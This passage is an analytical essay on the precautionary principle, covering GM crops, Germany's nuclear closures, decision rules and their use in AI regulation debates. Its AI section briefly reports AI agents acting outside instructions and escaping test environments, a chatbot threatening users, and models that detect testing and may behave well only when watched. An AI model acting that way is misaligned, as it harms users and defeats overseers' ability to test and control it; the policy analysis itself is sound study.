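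The committee was less positive about farming. It found that Bt crops had reduced losses to insects and the use of insecticides, but it found no sign that GM crops had made American yields rise faster than before. Weeds had become resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate where farmers relied heavily on it, and the committee called this resistance a major agricultural problem.

Later research has mostly supported these findings. After a French team claimed in 2012 that GM maize caused tumours, European researchers fed it to rats for two years and found no harm. In 2018 Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues combined 21 years of field data on maize and found that GM varieties yielded more and contained about 29% less of the poisons that moulds produce. However, insects in several countries have evolved resistance to Bt crops.

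Insect-resistant aubergine is the clearest example of the benefits that cautious countries gave up. India blocked it in 2010, while farmers in neighbouring Bangladesh began planting it in 2014. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues found in a randomised trial there that the crop raised yields by more than 40% and that farmers sprayed less pesticide.

A much larger claim concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that its delay had deprived India of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. They assumed the rice could have been ready by 2002, but years later breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties. Opponents are therefore responsible for only part of the delay. They remain influential, though, and a Philippine court halted commercial cultivation in 2024.

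The warning that approved GM foods would make people ill was a false alarm. The evidence against it was already strong in 2013, when Hansen and Tickner listed "genetically modified organisms" among the unresolved cases, though that label covers many crops and many possible harms. The warnings about resistant weeds and insects were right. Monarchs may have suffered from GM crops in another way, because weedkiller-tolerant crops let farmers remove most of the milkweed from their fields. Scientists disagree about how much this contributed to the butterfly's decline.

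Steel's critics see GM crops as a test of his approach. A reviewer of his *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if scientists lean towards finding harm, and regulators then apply a cautious rule to their findings, they count the same possible harm two or three times. Someone who wants a safety margin should know how large it is, which is difficult if several people have each added their own.

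### Germany's nuclear closures

Germany had 17 working reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. The government took eight offline almost at once and never restarted them. It closed the others in stages, the last three in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how the phase-out affected air pollution. Demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power had also changed after 2011, so they needed to separate the effect of the reactor closures from these other changes. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each power station would produce in given conditions, then ran it with and without the closures. Comparing the two runs showed which stations had run more because of the closures. Most of the extra electricity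 came from coal and imports.

They then estimated how many people living near those stations would die from the extra pollution. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports 1,100 deaths a year, excluding people in neighbouring countries. Valued at $7.9 million each, these deaths made up $8.7 billion of a total annual cost of about $12 billion. The journal version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered the total to €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

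Other estimates differ widely. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, put the toll at 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts it at more than 20,000 deaths and 730 million tonnes. WePlanet attributes those emissions to 800 terawatt-hours of lost nuclear electricity, or about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A typical coal-fired station emits about that much, so the group must have assumed that coal replaced nearly all of the lost output. Its figure therefore looks like an upper limit.

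Supporters of the phase-out reply that renewables replaced the reactors. Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity between 2010 and 2017, and its coal-fired output stayed about the same. But if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead. The supporters are right only if Germany would have built much less renewable power without the phase-out. That is possible, since the same political movement campaigned for both. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports still made up most of the shortfall after accounting for faster investment in renewables.

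Another reply is that the European Union caps carbon dioxide emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may have forced cuts elsewhere. This applies only to the climate, because the cap does not protect people who live near power stations from soot and sulphur.

The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of new nuclear waste. A rough calculation shows how large the first benefit would have to be. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 10,000 reactor-years, so closing ten reactors would prevent such an accident with a probability of about 0.1% a year. To justify even the lowest estimate of the annual cost, €3 billion, an accident would have to do €3 trillion of damage:

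€3 billion ÷ 0.001 = €3 trillion

This is about 20 times Japan's official estimate of the cost of Fukushima. An accident in a more crowded part of Germany could cost more than Fukushima, but German reactors faced no tsunamis. The closures therefore probably did more harm than they prevented, even if the true number of deaths is near the lower estimates.

Hansen and Tickner defend caution about nuclear power by pointing to the United States, where critics blame fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for ending reactor construction. Orders had collapsed before the accident. By late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand was growing slowly. This is a good answer for unbuilt reactors, but it does not apply to Germany, which closed working reactors for political reasons.

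The danger that led Germany to phase out nuclear power was real, as Chernobyl and Fukushima had shown. But the risk was small, and the government made the mistake of not giving enough weight to the larger one that would replace it.

### Warnings that seem wrong because people acted on them

If people heed a warning and the harm does not occur, the warning can look like a false alarm. Most people never noticed damage from a thinner ozone layer, in part because governments phased out CFCs. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the phase-out prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

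Nitrites in bacon prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. Critics later called the alarm over nitrites one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. But in 1978 the US Agriculture Department had made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of inspections, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines.

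One way to tell a false alarm from a harm that precautions prevented is to look at places where people did not take the precaution. By this test, swine flu was a false alarm. Four-fifths of Americans never received the vaccine, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so vaccination cannot explain its absence. American critics had also dismissed the danger of acid rain to forests, but a federal assessment in 1996 found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States and warned that it might spread if pollution did not fall.

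Researchers can also test the suspected mechanism directly, as they did with saccharin. Such tests work whether or not anyone restricted the product, so they can clear a substance even after people have stopped using it.

The record of GM food is harder to interpret. North Americans ate it for decades while most Europeans avoided it, which is good evidence that the approved crops are safe. But the Brazil nut soybean never reached consumers, because scientists who were worried about allergies tested it first.

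## Rules for deciding before the evidence is complete

Before anyone sold the Brazil nut soybean, a laboratory test could determine whether it caused allergies. Regulators often lack such a test or would have to wait decades for the results. Scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed rules for deciding without that evidence.

### Twelve lessons from the case histories

The best-known advice comes from the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*. For the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency chose 14 well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. Most of its authors had taken part in the events they described. Joseph Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, wrote about CFCs. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had studied workers exposed to it and spent years in government trying to reduce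 their exposure.

For the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency also took advice from its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health specialists, and had outside experts review the case studies. The agency added old cases such as lead, mercury and DDT, and some whose outcomes were not yet known, such as nanotechnology.

These authors knew the evidence very well, but people who have fought for a ban may remember the early evidence as clearer than it looked to others.

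The twelve lessons, drawn from the 2001 cases, ask four things of regulators:

| Task | Lessons |
|---|---|
| Look for what is missing | Allow for ignorance as well as risk and uncertainty; pay for long-term monitoring; search for blind spots; help disciplines learn from each other; check how people really use a product |
| Compare the options | Examine the claimed benefits as well as the risks; assess alternatives and favour varied, adaptable technologies |
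| Get broad and independent advice | Use the knowledge of workers and local people; consider different groups' values; stay independent of interested parties |
| Act in time | Remove institutional obstacles; reduce possible harm once there are reasonable grounds for concern |

Some of the advice is practical. Regulators assumed that PCBs would stay inside sealed equipment, but they leaked and people dumped them illegally. During the BSE crisis, British slaughterhouses widely broke the rules for separating risky offal from meat, which workers knew but senior officials did not. But workers can also be wrong. Some asbestos workers saw healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party and concluded that the dust was harmless, overlooking those who had died from it.

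The lessons can conflict, because most of them call for more knowledge and the last warns against waiting for it. Broad research into a new product tends to support caution by revealing more ways the product might do harm, but broad research into existing damage can have the opposite effect, because each new possible cause weakens the case against the others. The European Environment Agency found that research on the decline of birds around North America's Great Lakes kept turning up more possible causes. French officials faced the same problem when mites and disease could also explain the loss of bees.

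The agency recommends setting the level of proof case by case, by weighing the consequences of each possible mistake. Its example is a cholera outbreak in London in 1854. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of 83 people who had died in one area had drunk from the Broad Street pump. Most experts thought cholera spread through the air, but Snow persuaded the authorities to remove the pump's handle. If he had been wrong, removing it would have inconvenienced people for a while. This reasoning is much harder to apply to a cod fishery that employs 30,000 people.

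### The strong version and the charge of paralysis

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, campaigners and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger precautionary principle than the Rio declaration's. Their statement, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. Under the principle, decision-makers should also consult those affected and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

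The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. A government following such a rule would have to close a nuclear reactor because it might have an accident, and keep it open because smoke from the coal plants replacing it would kill people.

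Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely a disaster is and what other effects a regulation will have. These habits may explain why a false alarm spreads, but they do not show that any particular warning is false. Yandell Henderson, for example, was right to fear leaded petrol when it was an unfamiliar new product.

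Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that putting the burden of proof on firms makes them responsible for researching the risks of their products. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to learn about its risks. This is a good answer on incentives, and the history of leaded petrol supports it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that the burden need not require firms to prove absolute safety, only to meet some agreed standard.

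But Sachs's point about research does not settle what a regulator should do when the restriction is also dangerous. A government that wants to stop spraying houses with DDT needs evidence about malaria as well as DDT.

### Planning for the worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle based on the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is too cautious for general use. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

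Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- Nobody can estimate the odds with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Banning CFC spray cans in the 1970s fits these conditions fairly well. Estimates of ozone loss kept changing, the suspected mechanism was credible, and pumps or other gases worked nearly as well as CFCs. Giving up fossil fuels in 1965 would have failed the second condition, because people cared a great deal about what they would have lost.

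Sunstein's objection doesn't affect Gardiner's version, which does not apply when the precaution could itself be disastrous. But Steel points out that under such strict conditions the decision is fairly easy and many other rules would lead to the same answer. Gardiner's version offers little help with the difficult trade-offs that make up most environmental disputes.

In harder cases, even two cautious rules can disagree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the example of a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. He scored the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5:

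| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the lake's managers should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if they treat the lake. Minimax regret is based on how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Treating the lake falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so under this rule they should treat it. Because the two rules lead to different choices, telling the managers to be careful would not settle whether to treat the lake.

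### Proportionate and consistent precautions

Steel's own version is more flexible. Its users specify, for each case, how serious the threat is, how much evidence there is for it, and what to do about it. The response must be proportionate, which he defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle that recommends it does not also rule it out, and efficient if it is the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

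The rule "if an energy source might kill a thousand people, stop using it" would close Germany's reactors, but it would also forbid the coal that largely replaced them, so it cannot justify that closure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how Steel applies the tests to climate change. Warming could severely harm many millions of people, whereas an effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1–3.5% by 2050. Steel does not regard that loss as a catastrophe, so a principle against catastrophes can recommend the tax without also forbidding it.

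This is the best answer to Sunstein, because it accepts that precautions carry risks and therefore requires each one to pass a test. It leaves a lot to judgement, though. The reviewer objects that Steel never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Steel also calls damage irreversible if recovery takes a long time, without saying how long. Regulators can often determine the result by choosing these definitions.

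The precautionary principle may have problems beyond how it is defined. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two plausible versions of the principle are difficult to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

### What waiting is worth

Two economics papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), showed that delaying an irreversible decision can be better than making it now if one may learn more in the meantime. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Waiting would let the planners fell the trees later if they still wanted to, whereas an old forest could not be restored once felled.

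Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that adopting it causes an irreversible loss of 50. On average, adopting it now is worth:

10 + 10 − (0.3 × 50) = 5

A regulator who compares this only with never adopting it, which is worth 0, will approve it. But suppose that by waiting one period she can find out whether it is harmful. She gives up the first benefit, then adopts the technology only if it is safe:

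0.7 × 10 = 7

Waiting is better, even though she has no special dislike of risk, because it lets her avoid the loss and still keep some of the benefit.

If the chance of harm is *p*, adopting now is worth 20 − 50*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 25%. Below that, adopting now is better because the benefit lost by waiting is greater than the expected harm avoided.

All this assumes that she learns something by waiting. If she knows no more after one period than before, adopting the technology then is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so she will never adopt it and waiting is worth nothing.

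Most studies fall somewhere in between. Suppose a study always clears safe technologies but misses some harmful ones. Each harmful technology it misses brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 50, or −40 overall. If the study misses one harmful technology in six, waiting is worth:

7 − (0.3 × 1/6 × 40) = 5

Delaying a technology to study it is better than adopting it at once only if the study would catch more than five-sixths of harmful technologies. When the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales of leaded petrol in 1925, the pause achieved little because a committee used the time for a study that could hardly have detected slow poisoning.

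Governments could learn more from a moratorium on deep-sea mining, because biologists know which surveys they need. But governments will learn little unless someone pays for those surveys.

In this example, waiting means not using the technology. When officials wait for more evidence about a product already on sale, exposure continues, so the argument supports acting sooner. Precautions can also be hard to reverse, as when a country dismantles its reactors. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delaying irreversible decisions holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

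### Approval before sale and "no data, no market"

Governments can give themselves time to learn by requiring approval before sale. The classic example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in some 10,000 children worldwide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it without better data. She worried mainly about nerve damage in adults, but the delay lasted long enough for doctors elsewhere to discover the malformations. Requiring approval can therefore protect people even from harms that regulators weren't looking for.

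American law was much more permissive about industrial chemicals. A 1976 act let companies keep selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without new tests, and required the EPA to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. In 40 years the agency used this power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Congress relaxed the requirements on the EPA in 2016.

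The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, puts more of the burden of showing that chemicals are safe on companies. Under its rule of "no data, no market", anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and larger amounts require more tests. Earlier European law required tests for new chemicals but exempted about 100,000 existing ones, which gave companies a reason to keep using the older ones.

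Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the last main deadline, in 2018, but registration does not mean that anyone has judged a chemical safe. The European Chemicals Agency found important information missing from roughly three-quarters of the registrations it checked that year, though it tended to pick suspicious ones.

It is harder to tell whether REACH has made people healthier, because many of the diseases take decades to appear. The chemicals agency, which runs the system, forecast that restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 would cost about €0.5 billion a year and bring benefits of €2.1 billion. Nobody has yet checked this forecast against what happened.

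### Staged release with monitoring

Some harms appear only when people use a technology on a large scale. In that case a regulator can allow limited use first. In the example above, suppose that only use can reveal the harm, and she allows a tenth of full use in the first period. If benefits and losses shrink in proportion, this is worth:

0.7 × (1 + 10) + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 6.5

That is better than the 5 from adopting the technology fully at once. The calculation assumes that the harm shows up during the trial.

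Britain tried something similar with genetically modified crops from 1999. Researchers split about 60 fields of each crop in two, sowing one half with a weedkiller-tolerant variety and the other with an ordinary one. The modified beet and spring oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for wildlife, while modified maize left more. In 2004 the government rejected the beet and rape and conditionally accepted the maize. The trials could compare the effects on weeds and insects within a few years, but they could not have shown how growing the crops nationwide would affect birds.

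Monitoring after approval works best for harms that are rare and distinctive. In 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Trials with about 10,000 vaccinated infants had found five cases of a dangerous bowel blockage, too few to rule out chance. Within a year doctors had reported enough cases for officials to suspend vaccination, and researchers later put the risk at about one in 10,000. Makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in trials of more than 60,000 infants.

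Withdrawing RotaShield made sense in the United States, where few children died of rotavirus. In poorer countries it was killing several hundred thousand children a year, and the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

A much larger harm can go unnoticed when it takes the form of a common disease. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the American market for five years, until 2004, and David Graham and colleagues estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Detecting this kind of harm takes large trials or a systematic comparison of medical records.

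### Bonds and liability

Governments can also make companies pay for the damage they do, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. Liability works poorly when the damage takes decades to appear. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not decide to ban the last type of asbestos in use until a century later. By then asbestos diseases were killing about 3,000 people a year there, according to the European Environment Agency.

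Some North American insurers were wary of covering asbestos risks by 1918, but the insurance industry did not stay cautious, and claims later cost it billions of dollars. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. A firm that expects to be bankrupt or under new management before claims arrive has much less reason to be careful.

A bond deals with part of this problem by requiring the company to set money aside or buy a guarantee in advance. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required bonds from oil and gas producers. He reported in 2019 that small producers' environmental record improved substantially and their output fell, while large producers' output hardly changed. This is good evidence that bonds can work for a familiar harm such as a leaking well.

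Regulators cannot set a sensible bond for a harm they have not thought of. They would also struggle to put a price on the extinction of deep-sea animals that nobody has described. A company can treat a bond that is too low as a fee, and a very high bond amounts to a ban.

### Permitting first and correcting later

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the opposite approach "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, governments would allow new technologies by default and act only when someone has good evidence of serious harm. Most inventions do no great damage, and users often discover benefits that neither the inventors nor the regulators foresaw. Victims of a harmful product may complain that officials approved it, but people who would have benefited from a blocked product may never know.

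The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle* asserts that governments have caused tens of thousands of deaths by applying the precautionary principle. Supporters of precaution accept that too much of it can do harm. Poul Harremoës, who chaired the editorial team of the 2001 *Late lessons*, said that "over-precaution can also be expensive", according to GMWatch's *European Environment Agency draws key lessons from history on using precaution* (2002).

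Drug regulation offers some of the best evidence. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new American drugs fell by more than half after Congress required proof that they worked. Tougher rules probably caused only part of this, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. These estimates strongly support faster reviews, but they do not show that drugs would be safe enough without review.

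The case for permitting first is strongest when people can reverse the harm. In the example above, suppose the regulator could spot the damage after one period and withdraw the technology, which would limit the loss to 25. Adopting it at once would then be worth:

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (10 − 25) = 9.5

This is better than the 7 from waiting. A faulty appliance that its maker can recall fits this description fairly well. Carbon dioxide does not, because the deep sea would take centuries to recover even if people removed the gas from the air.

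Somebody also has to look for the damage and have the power to stop it. After Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, independent researchers studied the problem and governments were willing to act, but for decades there was very little independent research on leaded petrol and very little government willingness to restrict it.

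## How these cases are used in debates about AI

A central question in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is now whether to restrict a technology before anyone has established its harms, and writers on both sides appeal to history. Strine (2025) points out in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that society has long experience of companies developing technologies that can both improve lives and do massive harm. The two sides disagree about which experience to learn from. Those who want early rules tend to cite tobacco and oil, while those who fear overreaction cite electricity, railways and the printing press.

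### Tobacco, oil and the demand for evidence

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that if regulators must have strong evidence before they act, they may never get it.

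The three computer scientists argue partly from history. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. The computer scientists print a passage from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about the California bill beside 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because people also asked for better evidence that genetically modified food was dangerous, and they were right to ask. The demand was unreasonable for tobacco in 1965 because the US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer the year before.

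Their argument about who holds the evidence is stronger. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down their products' dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A good safety record can also mislead people, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

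Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately.

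They propose 15 goals of the second kind. Developers would register their most capable models with the government, report serious incidents and have an independent party assess the risks and publish its methods, its findings and what access it had. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals, and the United States, Britain and Canada one each. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent assessment.

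These proposals would make waiting more useful because regulators would learn something in the meantime. But regulators can receive documents and still lack the information they need, as happened with the many incomplete chemical registrations under the EU's REACH rules.

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended rules that produce evidence about "frontier" models, the most capable ones. This is notable because Rishi Bommasani was first author of an earlier article that Casper and colleagues had criticised as vague and compromised by its authors' undisclosed ties to industry.

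The California group draws a different lesson from each of its main cases. It uses the early internet to show that design choices persist. Engineers built the network for a small, trusted community, and its security weaknesses remained after a student's program infected 5–10% of connected computers in a day in 1988. The group cites tobacco as a reason to make companies disclose what they know. It concludes from energy companies' accurate private projections of warming that outsiders should check what companies claim about risk. It says it does not assume AI companies have the same motives.

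The oil companies are a weaker example than the group suggests, because governments already had equally good forecasts from independent scientists and did little in response. Leaded petrol would support the point better, because it took an outsider, Clair Patterson, to expose the flaw in the industry's research. The group also presents American pesticide regulation as a good balance between safety and farming, but doesn't mention that the rules largely exempt insecticide-coated seed.

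In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI companies were following the tobacco industry's example by overwhelming regulators with technical studies. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of proposed rules or requests for information from American federal agencies. Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and those from universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

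Tran and colleagues conclude that industry cannot overwhelm regulators through public comments alone. They also see a conflict between companies' calls for evidence-based policy and the little evidence they supply, and suggest that the calls may be a delaying tactic. Their data cannot establish this. The number of citations is a poor measure of their quality, the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported, and companies can also influence officials through lobbying and the press.

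### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues go much further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They combine the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They say the EU's AI Act and a 2024 Council of Europe treaty do not meet this duty because neither deals with extinction.

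People who argue that states' duty of precaution should extend to AI acknowledge that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it probable. This makes their case harder than the one that small island states brought over greenhouse gases. When the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied the precautionary approach in 2024, scientists had already measured the warming and acidification. A court that extended the duty to AI would have to decide how much evidence of an unprecedented event is enough. It would also have to say what states must do, because the precautionary principle does not specify whether they should require licences, impose a ban or set up a research programme.

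### Resilience and the regulation of effects

The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If change is that gradual, people have time to notice problems and respond.

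Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They oppose both requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They argue that such restrictions would leave a few companies in control, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone.

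Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing to limit damage from whatever goes wrong. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, so they would rely on email filters and staff training to stop the fraud. They also support transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. They largely agree with Casper and colleagues on these measures and disagree mainly about restricting models in advance.

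Resilience suits harms that people can see and repair. It would have been a poor policy for CFCs, because the gases already in the air keep destroying ozone for decades after people notice the damage.

The essay also assumes that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, and recent events count against this. Dmytro Sizov reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) that, since late August, new cases had emerged every week or two of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) acting outside their instructions. In some cases, the agents had got out of the companies' own test environments. Slow adoption does not protect outsiders from a system that can do damage before anyone adopts it.

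*History's message about regulating AI*, an older Brookings article, recommends regulating a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. It cites an Ohio school board that called the steam railway "a device of Satan" and others who thought passing trains would stop hens from laying. Governments sensibly ignored such fears and regulated railway fares and workers' safety.

These examples are as selective as those in *Late lessons from early warnings*, but nearly all the warnings here were false. Regulating a technology's effects also works only for effects that somebody has identified. The same railways burned coal, and no Victorian regulator was considering how the carbon dioxide would affect the sea. Brookings concedes that AI leaves less time to react than earlier inventions did. The spindle, for example, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. The article's reassurance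 that researchers had largely given up trying to mirror human thinking is now badly out of date.

### How far the comparison holds

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with persistent industrial chemicals and remarks that every analogy for AI is also an argument about who should control it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually want arms control, and those who compare it to electricity usually want investment.

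In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examined four popular analogues for AI: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that none fits completely. Governments have controlled uranium and missiles far better than knowledge or software, and American export controls failed to stop encryption programs from spreading. Biologists kept to a voluntary pause on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, but they were a small community that agreed on a narrow set of safety risks, and AI researchers have no such agreement.

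Leaded petrol took over about 90% of the American market within about 13 years of its first sale, so the environmental cases differ from AI less in speed of adoption than people often assume. They differ more in how fast the product changes. Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1965 as in 1923, so Patterson's findings applied to all of it. AI companies replace their models within months, and small changes can alter how safe a model is, so an assessment may be out of date soon after it appears.

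Most of the environmental harms were by-products. Cars still ran after refiners took the lead out of petrol, and refrigerators worked without CFCs. Some harms from AI are similar, such as errors in medical advice, and better engineering can reduce them. Others follow from the ability that makes a system useful. A model that finds security flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, so it may not be possible to remove the harm and keep the benefit. DDT is a closer match for these cases, because the property that killed pests also killed harmless insects.

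AI is easier to measure in some respects, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody could do with the northern cod. But good test results may not carry over to ordinary use, as with the field trials of neonicotinoids. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Unlike chemicals, models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to evidence cited by Bommasani and colleagues, so a dangerous model might behave well only during the test.

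Slow effects on a whole society would be the hardest to measure. Once nearly everybody uses AI, researchers will have few unexposed people to compare with the rest. The lack of an unexposed comparison group was also the flaw in Robert Kehoe's work on lead.

Although few companies can build frontier models, responsibility for harm from AI can be harder to assign than it was for CFCs. The difficulty often depends on how the AI is used. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about whether social media feeds, which also run on AI, have harmed their users. A fraud may involve several models and many requests that look innocent individually.

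Whether the use of an AI model can be reversed depends mainly on how the company releases it. A company that hosts the model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, far faster than any regulator could clear leaded petrol from filling stations. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, much as nobody could recover CFCs from the air. Lock-in makes even a hosted model hard to withdraw once hospitals and businesses depend on it.

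Since AI includes many systems and uses, it makes more sense to match cases to particular risks than to look for one that fits AI as a whole:

| Risk from AI | Closest case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Small, repeated errors, such as a hiring system that ranks some groups slightly lower | Leaded petrol, which did a little harm to each of many millions of people | Researchers can rerun the system with altered applications |
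| Loss of human control over advanced AI | CFCs between 1974 and 1985, when scientists had a mechanism but had not seen the main damage | Chemists could measure each reaction, while nobody can calculate this risk |
| Companies cutting corners because rivals might | Trawling, where a port that stopped left more fish for the others | A few large companies can negotiate more easily than thousands of fishermen |
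| Gradual decline of journalism and public trust | Biodiversity loss, which has many causes and a shifting baseline | Trust is even harder to count than species |
| Rules that keep useful systems from people | Insect-resistant aubergine in India | AI has many more uses, so the forgone benefits are harder to estimate |
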